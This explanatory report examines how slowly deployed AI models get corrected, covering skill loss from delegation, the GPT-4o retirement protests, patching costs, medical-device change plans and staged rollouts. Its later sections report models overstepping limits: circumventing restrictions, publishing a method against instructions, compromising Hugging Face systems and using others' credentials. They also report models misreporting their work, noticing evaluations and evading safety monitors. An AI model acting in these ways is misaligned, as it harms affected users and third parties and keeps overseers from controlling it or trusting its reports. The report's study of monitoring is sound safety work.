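If a person always delegates the same share of tasks, their skill settles at a single level. With $\Delta = 2$, someone who always delegates a tenth of the tasks ends up with a skill of 0.82. When the share can change, the two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation. Weaker skill makes the AI look better by comparison, so the person delegates more, practices less and loses more skill. The reverse can also happen, with stronger skill leading to less delegation and more practice.

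For each starting level of skill, there is a critical level of delegation above which people eventually lose their skill and below which they eventually reach full skill. This level is lower for less skilled people, so a beginner can cross it with modest use. With $a = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 2$, the critical level is one third for a person whose starting skill is 0.5.

This explains why an intervention can work early and fail late. Suppose an employer makes a one-time cut that halves the share of tasks a worker delegates, then lets the worker adjust freely. A worker with a skill of 0.5 who delegates half of the tasks would drop to a quarter, which is below the critical level, and then recover full skill. If the employer waits, the worker's skill falls, delegation rises, and the critical level falls along with skill. Once delegation has passed two thirds, the critical level is below one third,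 so halving delegation leaves it above the critical level and only postpones the loss of skill. A larger cut could still work, but a worker with almost no skill left would have to stop delegating almost entirely.

Users can't delegate once the AI is withdrawn, so in this model their skill always recovers, but recovery takes longer the further skill has fallen. Someone with a skill level of 0.1 needs about four times as long to practise back to 0.5 as someone at 0.4. If users are in the declining group, withdrawing the AI in the third year of use would therefore affect them for longer than withdrawing it in the first.

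A better AI lowers the critical level for everyone. A correction that makes a model more accurate may therefore leave more people unable to work without it and make the next fault harder to correct.

Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show a qualitative pattern and have not fitted it to data on real people. Total loss of skill is an extreme outcome, and the loss is only partial in a variant where people learn by studying the AI's work. The model also assumes that people adjust their reliance based on results. A hospital can instead require unaided practice, which would keep delegation below the critical level even if the AI performs better.

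### The removal, return and retirement of GPT‑4o

GPT‑4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT‑5 as the default and removed GPT‑4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT‑4o as an option for paying users. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT‑4o's conversational style and warmth.

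Users who chose the restored model did not always get it. In September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the service could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. The switching led to further protest. OpenAI also gave the replacements, GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, more personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

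OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. It reported that by then only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Four days after the retirement, it removed the API name that gave programs the version used in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the newest dated copy still available in August 2026 was from November 2024, so people attached to the later version could not return to it.

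The retirement came 190 days after the first removal. OpenAI presented the change as a product replacement, not the repair of a fault, so this interval doesn't measure intervention lag. The episode does show that users can get a company to reverse a decision within days, and that making a replacement acceptable to them can take months. If removing GPT‑4o had been the only way to correct a serious fault, those months would have counted towards the lag, though OpenAI might then have refused to bring it back.

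*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some people had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their working methods around them. Others had named their companion and believed that it existed only in GPT‑4o, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

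Lai also linked the protest to the way OpenAI removed the model. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were almost twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. This is only an association, and all the posts came from 381 accounts, but it suggests that leaving the old model available for a while would reduce some of the anger without easing the loss itself.

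In an earlier case, the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role-play in 2023. This was closer to a correction, because the companions stayed and only their behaviour changed. Lai cites a case study by Ciriello and colleagues in which users saw the change as equivalent to their companion's death and felt grief and betrayal. A developer that corrects a companion's behaviour may therefore face similar protest to one that withdraws it.

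### Attachment to an agreeable style

The protest matters most for intervention lag if users were attached to the behaviour that needed correcting. Critics had faulted GPT‑4o for being too agreeable, and OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT‑5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A model with this fault would keep gaining defenders for as long as it stayed in use.

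Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT‑4o or opposing changes to it. Of these, 36.7% mentioned trust and the continuity of a relationship, and 30.6% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its responses. Of the posts that mentioned style or quality, 42% also mentioned the relationship, so many people seem to have connected the two. GPT‑4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

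But Wu's style category covers naturalness, empathy and understanding of context, none of which requires a model to agree with people. The markedly sycophantic update of April 2025 had also been gone for more than three months when the protest began, so it can't have been the version people wanted back. The ordinary GPT‑4o may still have been more agreeable than its successors, and users may have mistaken its flattery for warmth.

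No study seems to have measured how much of the attachment came from agreeableness. An experiment could give people versions of a model that are equally warm but differ in how readily they contradict a user, then compare how strongly people object to losing each one. If most of the attachment is to warmth, a developer could correct the agreeableness and keep most users content. OpenAI seems to have offered its warmth settings in that hope. If the attachment is to agreement itself, any real correction will feel like a loss to the users most affected by the fault.

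### Whether users' objections are evidence

Most ChatGPT users appear to have adjusted to the change. Wu counted only 6,270 accounts in the protest over eight months, averaging almost ten posts each, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. The change probably did little harm to a typical user.

However, OpenAI's figure of 0.1% is weaker evidence that users were content than it seems. Most people use a service's default model, and by then GPT‑4o was an option that paying users had to select. OpenAI also doesn't define which users it counted. Of the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000 people. An average across all users hides a group like this, but the people who lose the most are also the most likely to protest. In August 2025, protests from a small minority were enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision.

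Those who objected may also have been right, so dismissing every complaint as attachment could have missed real problems. Wu argues that developers should treat users' experience as evidence of what a change does in practice. Of the posts that gave reasons, 28.2% complained that nothing equivalent had replaced GPT‑4o. Some of the users Lai studied reported that GPT‑5 was less creative and less reliable for complex professional work. OpenAI accepted part of this criticism when it improved support for creative work in later models, and in January 2026 it was still promising to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses".

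Yet developers can't judge a change by user approval alone, as the sycophantic update of April 2025 showed. If a user complains that the new version writes worse stories, the developer can test this by asking readers to compare stories that both versions wrote from the same prompts, without telling them which version wrote which. If a user misses a companion, the loss is real and belongs in the correction cost, but it doesn't show that the old behaviour was safe. Many posts combine the two complaints, and separating them lengthens the decision stage even for a developer that takes both seriously.

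## Why teams patch a deployed model instead of redesigning it

Once a developer accepts that a reported fault is real, its team often patches the model first because a patch is quicker than a redesign, costs less at the start and is less likely to break what others have built on the model. But a patch leaves the cause of the fault in place. If the patch stays for years, this becomes a bigger problem because every later correction has to allow for both the patch and the cause.

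### The range of corrections

Developers can correct a deployed model at several levels. No study seems to have timed each kind of correction, so the speeds below are rough estimates. In one actual case, OpenAI rewrote a system prompt in April 2025, and the new version went live within a day.

| Correction | Likely time to act | What it leaves in place | Whom it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours | Everything the model learned in training | Users of the application that has the prompt |
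| Output filter | Hours to days, or longer if engineers must train it | A model that still produces the bad output | Users whose harmless requests it blocks |
| Limits on use or tools | Minutes to hours, if the controls exist | The model, and the fault in any use that remains | Everyone who relied on the restricted use |
| Further fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Most of what the model learned, perhaps including the unwanted ability | Dependents that meet negative flips |
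| Retraining | Weeks to months | The software, tools and stored data around the model | Most dependents |
| Rebuilding the surrounding system | Months | Little, if engineers found the right cause | Dependents that must reconnect or rewrite their software |

A system prompt works only as far as the model follows it, and it may not reach API customers, who usually write their own. An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it, so it works even when the model ignores instructions. But it needs something recognisable to look for, which makes malware easier to catch than flattery, since flattery can look just like deserved praise. Limiting an agent's tools avoids this problem, but removing its access to email, for example, blocks useful emails as well as harmful ones.

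Fine-tuning changes the model itself but may not remove the cause of a problem. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. Someone who finds the right prompt may still get those outputs.

Redesigning a system isn't always better than patching it. If a careless system prompt caused the fault, rewriting the prompt removes the cause. The financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records could have required approval for exports without retraining the model. A developer who spends months retraining a model with the same flawed reward signal can end up with the same fault.

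O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of correction. Four restrict who may use a model, how often people may use it, what they may use it for, and which capabilities or features it has. The fifth is shutdown. Only two of the 20 specific measures they list change the model's training: removing a dangerous capability and fine-tuning a narrower version for a particular application. The others restrict the model or withdraw it. This makes sense for an emergency plan, which has to limit the damage before anyone can repair the cause.

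Even a simple restriction can be very disruptive. If a developer shortens the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, any prompt above the new limit stops working. Restrictions can also last a long time. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company limits prompts per hour after criminals misuse its model. It lifts the limit several months later, after it has identified the criminals and added more safeguards.

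### The choice in engineer-weeks

Suppose a patch takes 2 engineer-weeks to build and 1 more each month to maintain, where an engineer-week is one engineer's work for a week. A redesign takes 20 engineer-weeks, plus 0.5 for each dependent that has to adapt. With $n$ dependents, the patch stays cheaper for as long as the number of months $m$ satisfies

$$2 + m < 20 + 0.5n.$$

In an invented example, redesigning a model takes 25 engineer-weeks if it has 10 dependents and 70 if it has 100. Patching takes less total work than redesigning for the first 23 months with 10 dependents, and for the first 68 months with 100. More dependents can therefore strengthen the case for patching by adding work only to the redesign.

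Many models are replaced before a redesign would save more work than it takes. GPT‑4o was ChatGPT's default model for about 15 months, and a team whose model will be in use for a similar time could patch it until it is replaced. This reasoning fails if the cause of the problem carries over to the next version, as it would if that version learned from the same reward signal or faulty database.

The example also assumes that one patch is enough. If the cause remains, it may produce new symptoms that need their own patches. If the team adds another patch every six months, and each takes 2 engineer-weeks to build and 1 engineer-week a month to maintain, the total reaches 24 engineer-weeks after one year and 70 after two.

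| Dependents | Cost of redesign | Patch cheaper for, with one patch | Patches cheaper for, with a new one every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 23 months | About 12 months |
| 100 | 70 | 68 months | 24 months |

Upkeep could rise even faster if patches interfere with each other. Five patches make ten pairs that might conflict, and engineers have to consider these possible conflicts whenever they change a patch.

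A team that considers each patch separately can miss the point at which a redesign would take less work. Suppose a model has 10 dependents and three patches, and the team is considering a fourth. The new patch would take 14 engineer-weeks over the next year, compared with 25 for a redesign. But a redesign would also end the upkeep on the other three patches. Keeping all four for the year would take 50 engineer-weeks, twice as much as the redesign.

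Postponing a redesign also adds work if the team will eventually need it anyway. If a model starts with 10 dependents and gains two a month, a team that patches it once and redesigns it after a year spends 14 engineer-weeks on the patch and 37 on the redesign. Redesigning at the start would have taken 25.

The choice also depends on who adapts the dependents' systems to the redesign. If dependents do this themselves, the redesign takes the developer only 20 engineer-weeks, and a single patch takes the developer less work than that for 18 months, however many dependents there are. Dependents then delay the redesign only if they can make the developer bear some of their burden, for example by demanding compensation or moving to a competitor.

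### Correction cascades

Sometimes the patch is another model. Sculley and colleagues describe a team that has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one. The quick solution is to train a second model that takes the original's output and learns a small correction. Other teams can then add corrections to that model's output, creating a *correction cascade*. Each addition makes it harder to work out the effect of improving the original.

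Suppose a courier company's national model forecasts delivery times that are 10 minutes too short for evenings in one city. An evening model adds 6 minutes and a city model adds the remaining 4, so customers there get accurate forecasts. If engineers repair the national model, the forecasts become 10 minutes too long. If they improve the evening model to add the full 10 minutes, the forecasts become 4 minutes too long. Improving either model alone makes the final forecast worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock".

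The company can solve this problem by retraining the later models whenever an earlier one changes, but its teams must then know about each other's models and coordinate their releases. Sculley and colleagues suggest avoiding the cascade by giving the original model the information it needs to tell the cases apart, such as the time and place of delivery. Otherwise, they recommend accepting the expense of building a separate model for the new problem.

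A patch in the system prompt can also make a model harder to redesign. If developers tell a flattering model to be blunt and later retrain it not to flatter people, the same instruction may make it rude. They therefore need to remove the instruction as part of the redesign, which is hard if nobody remembers why it was added.

Ordinary code around a model can also make redesign harder. Sculley and colleagues call the code that moves data into and out of a general-purpose machine-learning package *glue code*, and suggest that it may make up at least 95% of a mature system. Because this code is written to fit the quirks of one package, trying another can become too much work. Putting packages behind a common interface makes them easier to replace.

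Old code left in a live system can be dangerous too. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly checking which experimental branches a system still needs and removing the rest.

### Shortcuts that developers admit to

Programmers often mark a shortcut with a comment such as "TODO" or "HACK". Researchers call these shortcuts *self-admitted technical debt* and can trace how long the comments stay in the code. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compares 159 public projects built around language models with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 projects that use no machine learning.

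In the language-model projects, the comments survived for a median of 553 days. Developers removed 49.1% of them overall, but only 4.2% of those that were the first in their file. Selvanayagam and colleagues conclude that early shortcuts become part of a program's structure and then take too much work to revisit.

However, language models may have little to do with this. In the projects without machine learning, developers also removed only 4.2% of the first comments, and the median survival time was longer, at 776 days. A comment's long survival doesn't prove neglect either, because in the engineer-weeks example, a single patch still takes fewer engineer-weeks than a redesign after 18 months, even with only 10 dependents.

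The measurements are also noisy. The researchers checked 377 of the detected comments by hand and found that 44% did not describe technical debt. Developers sometimes fix a shortcut without deleting the comment that describes it.

The comments give clearer evidence of why people patch. In one, a programmer wrote "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3", referring to the tool that splits text into the pieces a model processes. In another, a programmer planned to remove some code once an outside software library was updated. Both were working around something they didn't control. Selvanayagam and colleagues treat these workarounds, along with postponed work to make models run faster, as new types of debt specific to language-model software. The study gives the combined share of the new types as 15% in one place and 22.4% in another, so it is unclear how common they are.

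*PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) examined comments in which developers admitted shortcuts, taken from public Python files that use commercial language models or related software libraries. Of the 998 comments classified, most described ordinary software problems, and 181 concerned problems specific to language models. The largest group within those 181 was about prompts, with 66 comments, including "TODO: refine the prompt template". The files date from January 2024 or earlier, so they may not represent the agents that companies build now.

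Both studies can count only the shortcuts that developers noticed and wrote down. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that most debt in prompts goes unrecorded, such as prompts with no owner or tests and instructions whose purpose nobody remembers. This is plausible, but a count of recorded problems can't show how many others exist. A team could look for unnecessary instructions by removing them one at a time and testing the result, much as Sculley and colleagues recommend for finding inputs that a model no longer needs.

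Technical debt can also affect safety. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* and identified 31 types of debt, which they linked to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. They argue that each kind of risk can increase the other, since an attacker may exploit a weak safety mechanism and a security breach may make a system behave unsafely. Only 8 of the 34 guidelines they collected concern safety, and the other 26 concern security. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often patches cause harm.

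### Owners and competitors

A team may patch a problem because someone else controls its cause. If a model returns dates in the wrong format, an API customer can write code in an afternoon to correct them but can't retrain the model. This also happens within companies. Sculley and colleagues describe models that depend on inputs owned by another team, which can change those inputs at any time. They also blame some unnecessary glue code on the separation between researchers who build machine-learning packages and engineers who use them, and suggest putting both on the same team.

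When customers work around a fault, the developer who could repair it may not hear about it. If 50 customers each spend half a week correcting the dates, they spend 25 engineer-weeks in total, more than the 20 the developer needs for the redesign in the earlier example. When the developer does repair the format, the change may break the customers' workarounds.

Competition also favours patches because they let a company keep selling its product during the repair, whereas restricting the model could send customers to less careful competitors. O'Brien and colleagues add that a company may see less point in restricting a model if it expects openly released models to match its capabilities soon. Competition could also lead to more faults that need correcting, if companies play down risks before release and rely on fixing problems later. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues saw evidence that some companies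 were delaying releases for safety tests while others were rushing products to market.

Competition can also encourage a redesign, because customers may leave a company that keeps patching if a rival sells a model without the fault. This pressure works best for faults that customers can see and care about, and it gives less protection to people harmed by a product they didn't choose.

### Change control plans for medical devices

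In regulated fields, a redesign may need new approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says that manufacturers in the United States generally have to file a supplement with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they change an approved medical device. A hospital that finds a fault in such a device can immediately add a manual check to its procedures, while the manufacturer may have to wait to correct the model.

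A *predetermined change control plan* is meant to remove this delay. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks manufacturers to describe the changes they expect to make, how they will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects the changes could have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

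*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The plan required the retrained version to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data was not used in training. The new version also had to perform no worse than the old one, within a set margin, for different groups of patients. Such a plan can cover retraining as well as small adjustments. These group averages could still hide negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

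*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan gives no blanket permission for new uses, autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model. The manufacturer has to specify the change in advance, but doesn't have to predict the fault it will fix. If the plan allows retraining on data from new hospitals, the manufacturer could use it to correct an unforeseen error, as long as such retraining is enough. A complete rebuild would probably still need a new submission.

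Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. Timing may explain some of this, since the FDA did not issue final guidance until December 2024. Some manufacturers may also not expect to change their models. The study's researchers think there are other barriers that nobody has identified yet.

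The plans also vary in how manufacturers will tell users about a change. Among those that covered notification, 70% relied on changes to labels or instructions and 30% included direct correspondence, with some using both. A hospital that doesn't reread the instructions could miss an update and keep relying on how the old version behaved.

The EU AI Act has a similar exception. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the law, unless the provider defined the change during the original assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. A provider that is unsure whether its definition covers a redesign may prefer a smaller change that clearly doesn't need a new assessment.

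### Patching as containment

A patch is often the right first response, even if a redesign would take less work over time. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the immediate damage, from remediation, which fixes the cause. Remediation can take a lot of experimentation and testing, partly to make sure the repair doesn't introduce new faults. Engineers who start redesigning before they understand the cause may also rebuild the wrong part. In April 2025, OpenAI put a new system prompt in place several days before it could give even a provisional account of what had gone wrong.

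Suppose a redesign takes 10 weeks and a patch immediately removes 80% of the harm. If the redesign still arrives on time, the patch reduces the total harm to users from 10 weeks' worth to two. But if the patch makes the problem seem less urgent and the redesign takes 50 weeks, users suffer as much in total as if the team had gone straight to the redesign, and any further delay leaves them worse off. With a patch that removed 95% of the harm, the redesign could take up to 200 weeks before users were worse off.

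This assumes the patch keeps working, which is less likely when someone is trying to defeat it. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, attackers find ways around a company's filters faster than it can repair them, so the company withdraws the model. Filters and prompts may suppress an accidental fault for months but fail within hours against a determined attacker.

Engineers usually intend a patch to be temporary, but someone needs to be responsible for removing it and know when to do so. The comment about waiting for a library update at least gave a condition that a later programmer could check. But of the 211 genuine comments in Selvanayagam and colleagues' sample, 68 were too vague to classify, and some consisted only of the word "TODO".

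A temporary patch should come with a record of the fault it addresses, a test that shows when it is no longer needed, and an expiry date. By that date, the patch's owner has to remove it or justify keeping it. The date will do little good if nobody has time to work on the cause, so the team also needs to assign engineers to the redesign when it installs the patch.

A permanent patch is sometimes the better choice, for example if the model is due to be retired in six months and its successor won't have the same fault. The team should still record the decision so that whoever launches the successor knows to leave the patch out.

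## What staged rollout can and cannot catch

Patches and redesigns can introduce new faults, so giving every user a new version at once is risky. In a *staged rollout*, the developer releases the version to a growing share of users and checks the results before each increase. If a check reveals a fault, the developer can stop while most users still have the old version.

### Forms of staged release

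Developers can try out a new version on real work in several ways, which differ mainly in who receives its answers.

| Form | Who receives the new version's answers | What it shows best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody, as the model answers copies of real requests | Changed answers to real requests | How people react to the answers |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Faults in long, real tasks | Problems specific to outsiders' work |
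| Opt-in testing | Volunteers | Faults that keen users notice and report | Problems of people who never volunteer |
| Canary release | A small random share of live traffic | Common faults in ordinary use | Rare or slow faults |
| A/B test | A random group, which the developer compares with users of the old version | Average differences on chosen measures | Anything outside those measures |
| Access for selected customers | Organisations that the developer picks | Faults in demanding professional work | Misuse, and trouble for less expert customers |

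A canary release checks whether anything breaks, while an A/B test measures which version does better. One random group can serve both purposes. OpenAI staged GPT‑2 differently in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over several months. Caution before each release mattered more because people downloaded the model and OpenAI couldn't take it back.

Shadow running exposes no user to the new version. It is safe with a chatbot answering copied questions but hard to do with an agent, which might send the same email twice if it receives a copied task. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a workaround in which staff take past conversations, remove identifying details and have different models continue from the same point. For agents, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and a record of what the real tools returned. OpenAI's *Safety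 overview* (2026) reports such a simulation for GPT‑6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, on more than 54,000 tasks from employees' use of its coding tool, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol.

A model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated tools and behave differently as a result. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how someone will evaluate them) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although people might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests seem more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a fault will occur.

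### How much use reveals a fault

Suppose a fault occurs independently in a share $p$ of conversations. The chance that it occurs at least once in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a fault occurs in a fraction $p$ of conversations, a staged rollout must include about $n = 3/p$ conversations for a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once. For a fault in 1 of 10,000 conversations, that is about 30,000 conversations. A service that has a million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to a canary, the limited release of the new version, would reach that number in three days.

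Someone also has to recognise the fault. If reviewers recognise one occurrence in five, the canary needs 150,000 conversations, which takes 15 days.

| How often the fault occurs | Days of a 1% canary if reviewers recognise every case | Days if they recognise one in five | Faulty conversations a day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 15 | 100 |
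| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 150 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 1 |

Few developers would run a canary for 300 days, but they can increase its share of traffic. Three days at 10% provide 300,000 conversations, enough to find a fault that occurs once in 100,000 if reviewers recognise it. Developers can therefore use a small first stage to look for common faults and a larger one to look for rarer faults.

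A stage without incidents also cannot rule out rare faults. If reviewers would recognise a fault and see none in 30,000 conversations, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or 100 faulty conversations a day after full release. By the same calculation, the 54,000 simulated Codex tasks would probably reveal a fault that occurs once in 18,000 tasks if the monitors recognised every case. If they recognised only one case in five, the fault would have to occur once in 3,600 tasks to be equally likely to be found.

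Faults often cluster among a few users, which makes them harder to find. Suppose a fault affects every conversation of one user in 10,000, perhaps because those people write in an uncommon language. If each user has ten conversations during the canary, 30,000 conversations come from only 3,000 people, and the chance that at least one of them is affected is about 26%.

The old version may also have the same fault at a lower rate, in which case seeing it once doesn't show that the new version is worse. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, a developer who knows the old rate exactly still needs about 120,000 conversations, or 12 days of the canary, for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level.

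### Finding a fault sooner, or with fewer dependents

A canary usually finds a fault later than a full launch would. With all its traffic on the new version, the same service would reach 30,000 conversations in about 43 minutes instead of three days. Either way, an average of three of those conversations would go wrong. The canary therefore lengthens the detection stage of intervention lag when that stage is measured from the first faulty conversation.

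The canary's advantage comes after detection. If the developer needs two days to decide on a correction and carry it out, about 200 more conversations would go wrong in that time after a full launch, compared with about two in the canary. The decision should also be easier with a canary because few people have adapted to the new version and the old one is still running for everyone else.

To find the fault sooner, the developer has to check for it before release or check more carefully. Shadow running and internal use can reveal a fault before any outside user encounters it. During the canary, reviewers who recognised every case instead of one in five could cut the wait from 15 days to three.

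### Monitoring during a rollout

Careful review is easier when few people have the new version. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is faulty, and an automated monitor catches 80% of those but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. The canary produces about 11 flags a day, which one person can read. Full release produces about 1,080 a day, and only 80 of them are for faulty conversations.

OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then be able to review the action before continuing, but an API task stops. A false alarm could therefore cause an outage for a customer whose software runs unattended.

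Monitors also miss some misbehavior. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to attempt sabotage. Blocking a suspicious action protects users, but it also prevents staff from learning what the model would have done next. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that finding rare failures may take prolonged observation.

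### The pause of an internal model

Internal use can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around it. Each step could look acceptable even when the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour.

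OpenAI paused internal access. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. They then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low-severity. After restoring limited access, it observed no serious circumvention for several weeks.

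This is good evidence for trying a model internally before release, although it comes entirely from the company that built the model. The replay was small, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same actions again. OpenAI doesn't say when the first failure or the pause happened, so outsiders can't calculate the intervention lag.

Some effects of the trial spread outside OpenAI. In one run, the model posted a new training method to a public code repository, despite instructions to share the results only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others had already seen it. Six successive record entries on the public benchmark cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. People wanted to use this method, but a faulty one could have spread the same way before OpenAI withdrew it.

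In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely only on sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment). OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

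### GPT‑6 Astra and its shelved successor

OpenAI gave selected organisations first access to GPT‑6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability. At that level, a model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, then confirmed the critical rating on 1 September.

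The release began two days later. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users and API developers were due to get access "in the coming days". The most advanced cyber capabilities remained limited to a small group of testers.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got the model first, partly so that they could protect themselves by addressing vulnerabilities. A few days' head start may help defenders, but it leaves little time to find uncommon faults in the model. The longer restriction on cyber work gave OpenAI more time to learn about that use, but it kept some legitimate defenders waiting.

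OpenAI stopped the next version, GPT‑6.1 Astra, before its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user and, in some tests, gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy" when tasks got difficult, so OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. Because the public never received this version, shelving it broke no customer's software.

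OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it shelved 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers on several paid ChatGPT plans had access from launch. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT‑6.2's descriptions of its work left out obstacles it had met more often than GPT‑6 Astra's did, and that OpenAI was still investigating why. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped 6.1, though the comparison with GPT‑6 Astra doesn't show whether 6.2 was better than 6.1. Evidently a developer can find a fault before release and still be unable to remove it, and OpenAI had to decide how much of this one to accept.

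GPT‑6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT‑6 Astra of recognising when someone was evaluating it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and the problems to get harder, so he interprets similar scores across versions as falling behind. His view may be too pessimistic for any particular test, but it is a reason to keep monitoring a model after it passes.

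### What the stages miss

A staged rollout can miss effects that take longer to appear than any stage lasts. Doctors may take months to lose a skill, and a feedback loop may show its effects only after the next retraining. Adding people to the trial doesn't solve this, because a two-week trial will miss a harm that takes six weeks of use to appear, even if half of all users take part.

Other faults appear only when many copies of the new version are running. Suppose agents meet at random, and a fault can occur only when both use the new version. In a 1% canary, only 1 in 10,000 meetings is between two agents on the new version. If agents meet a million times a day and 1 in 1,000 of those new-version meetings produces a fault, the canary would produce one fault every ten days, while full release would produce 1,000 a day. A developer could instead move a whole group of connected agents to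 the new version together, or test their interactions directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on unintended communication between agents.

User feedback does little to reveal faults that users like. In April 2025, for example, a sycophantic version of GPT‑4o got favourable results in A/B tests. Someone has to judge the answers by another standard, and experts could check, for instance, whether the model corrected a false claim, whether or not the user liked the correction.

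Developers can also miss faults that they have no measure for, even when they test for a similar fault. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models would attack the surrounding systems when given very hard tasks. GPT‑5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra in none. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain.

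OpenAI looks for unfamiliar faults with auditor agents that change a task, see how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Staff turn confirmed findings into fixed tests for later versions. Auditors can create rare situations that a canary might never encounter, but the frequency of a fault in their tests doesn't show how often it will occur in ordinary use.

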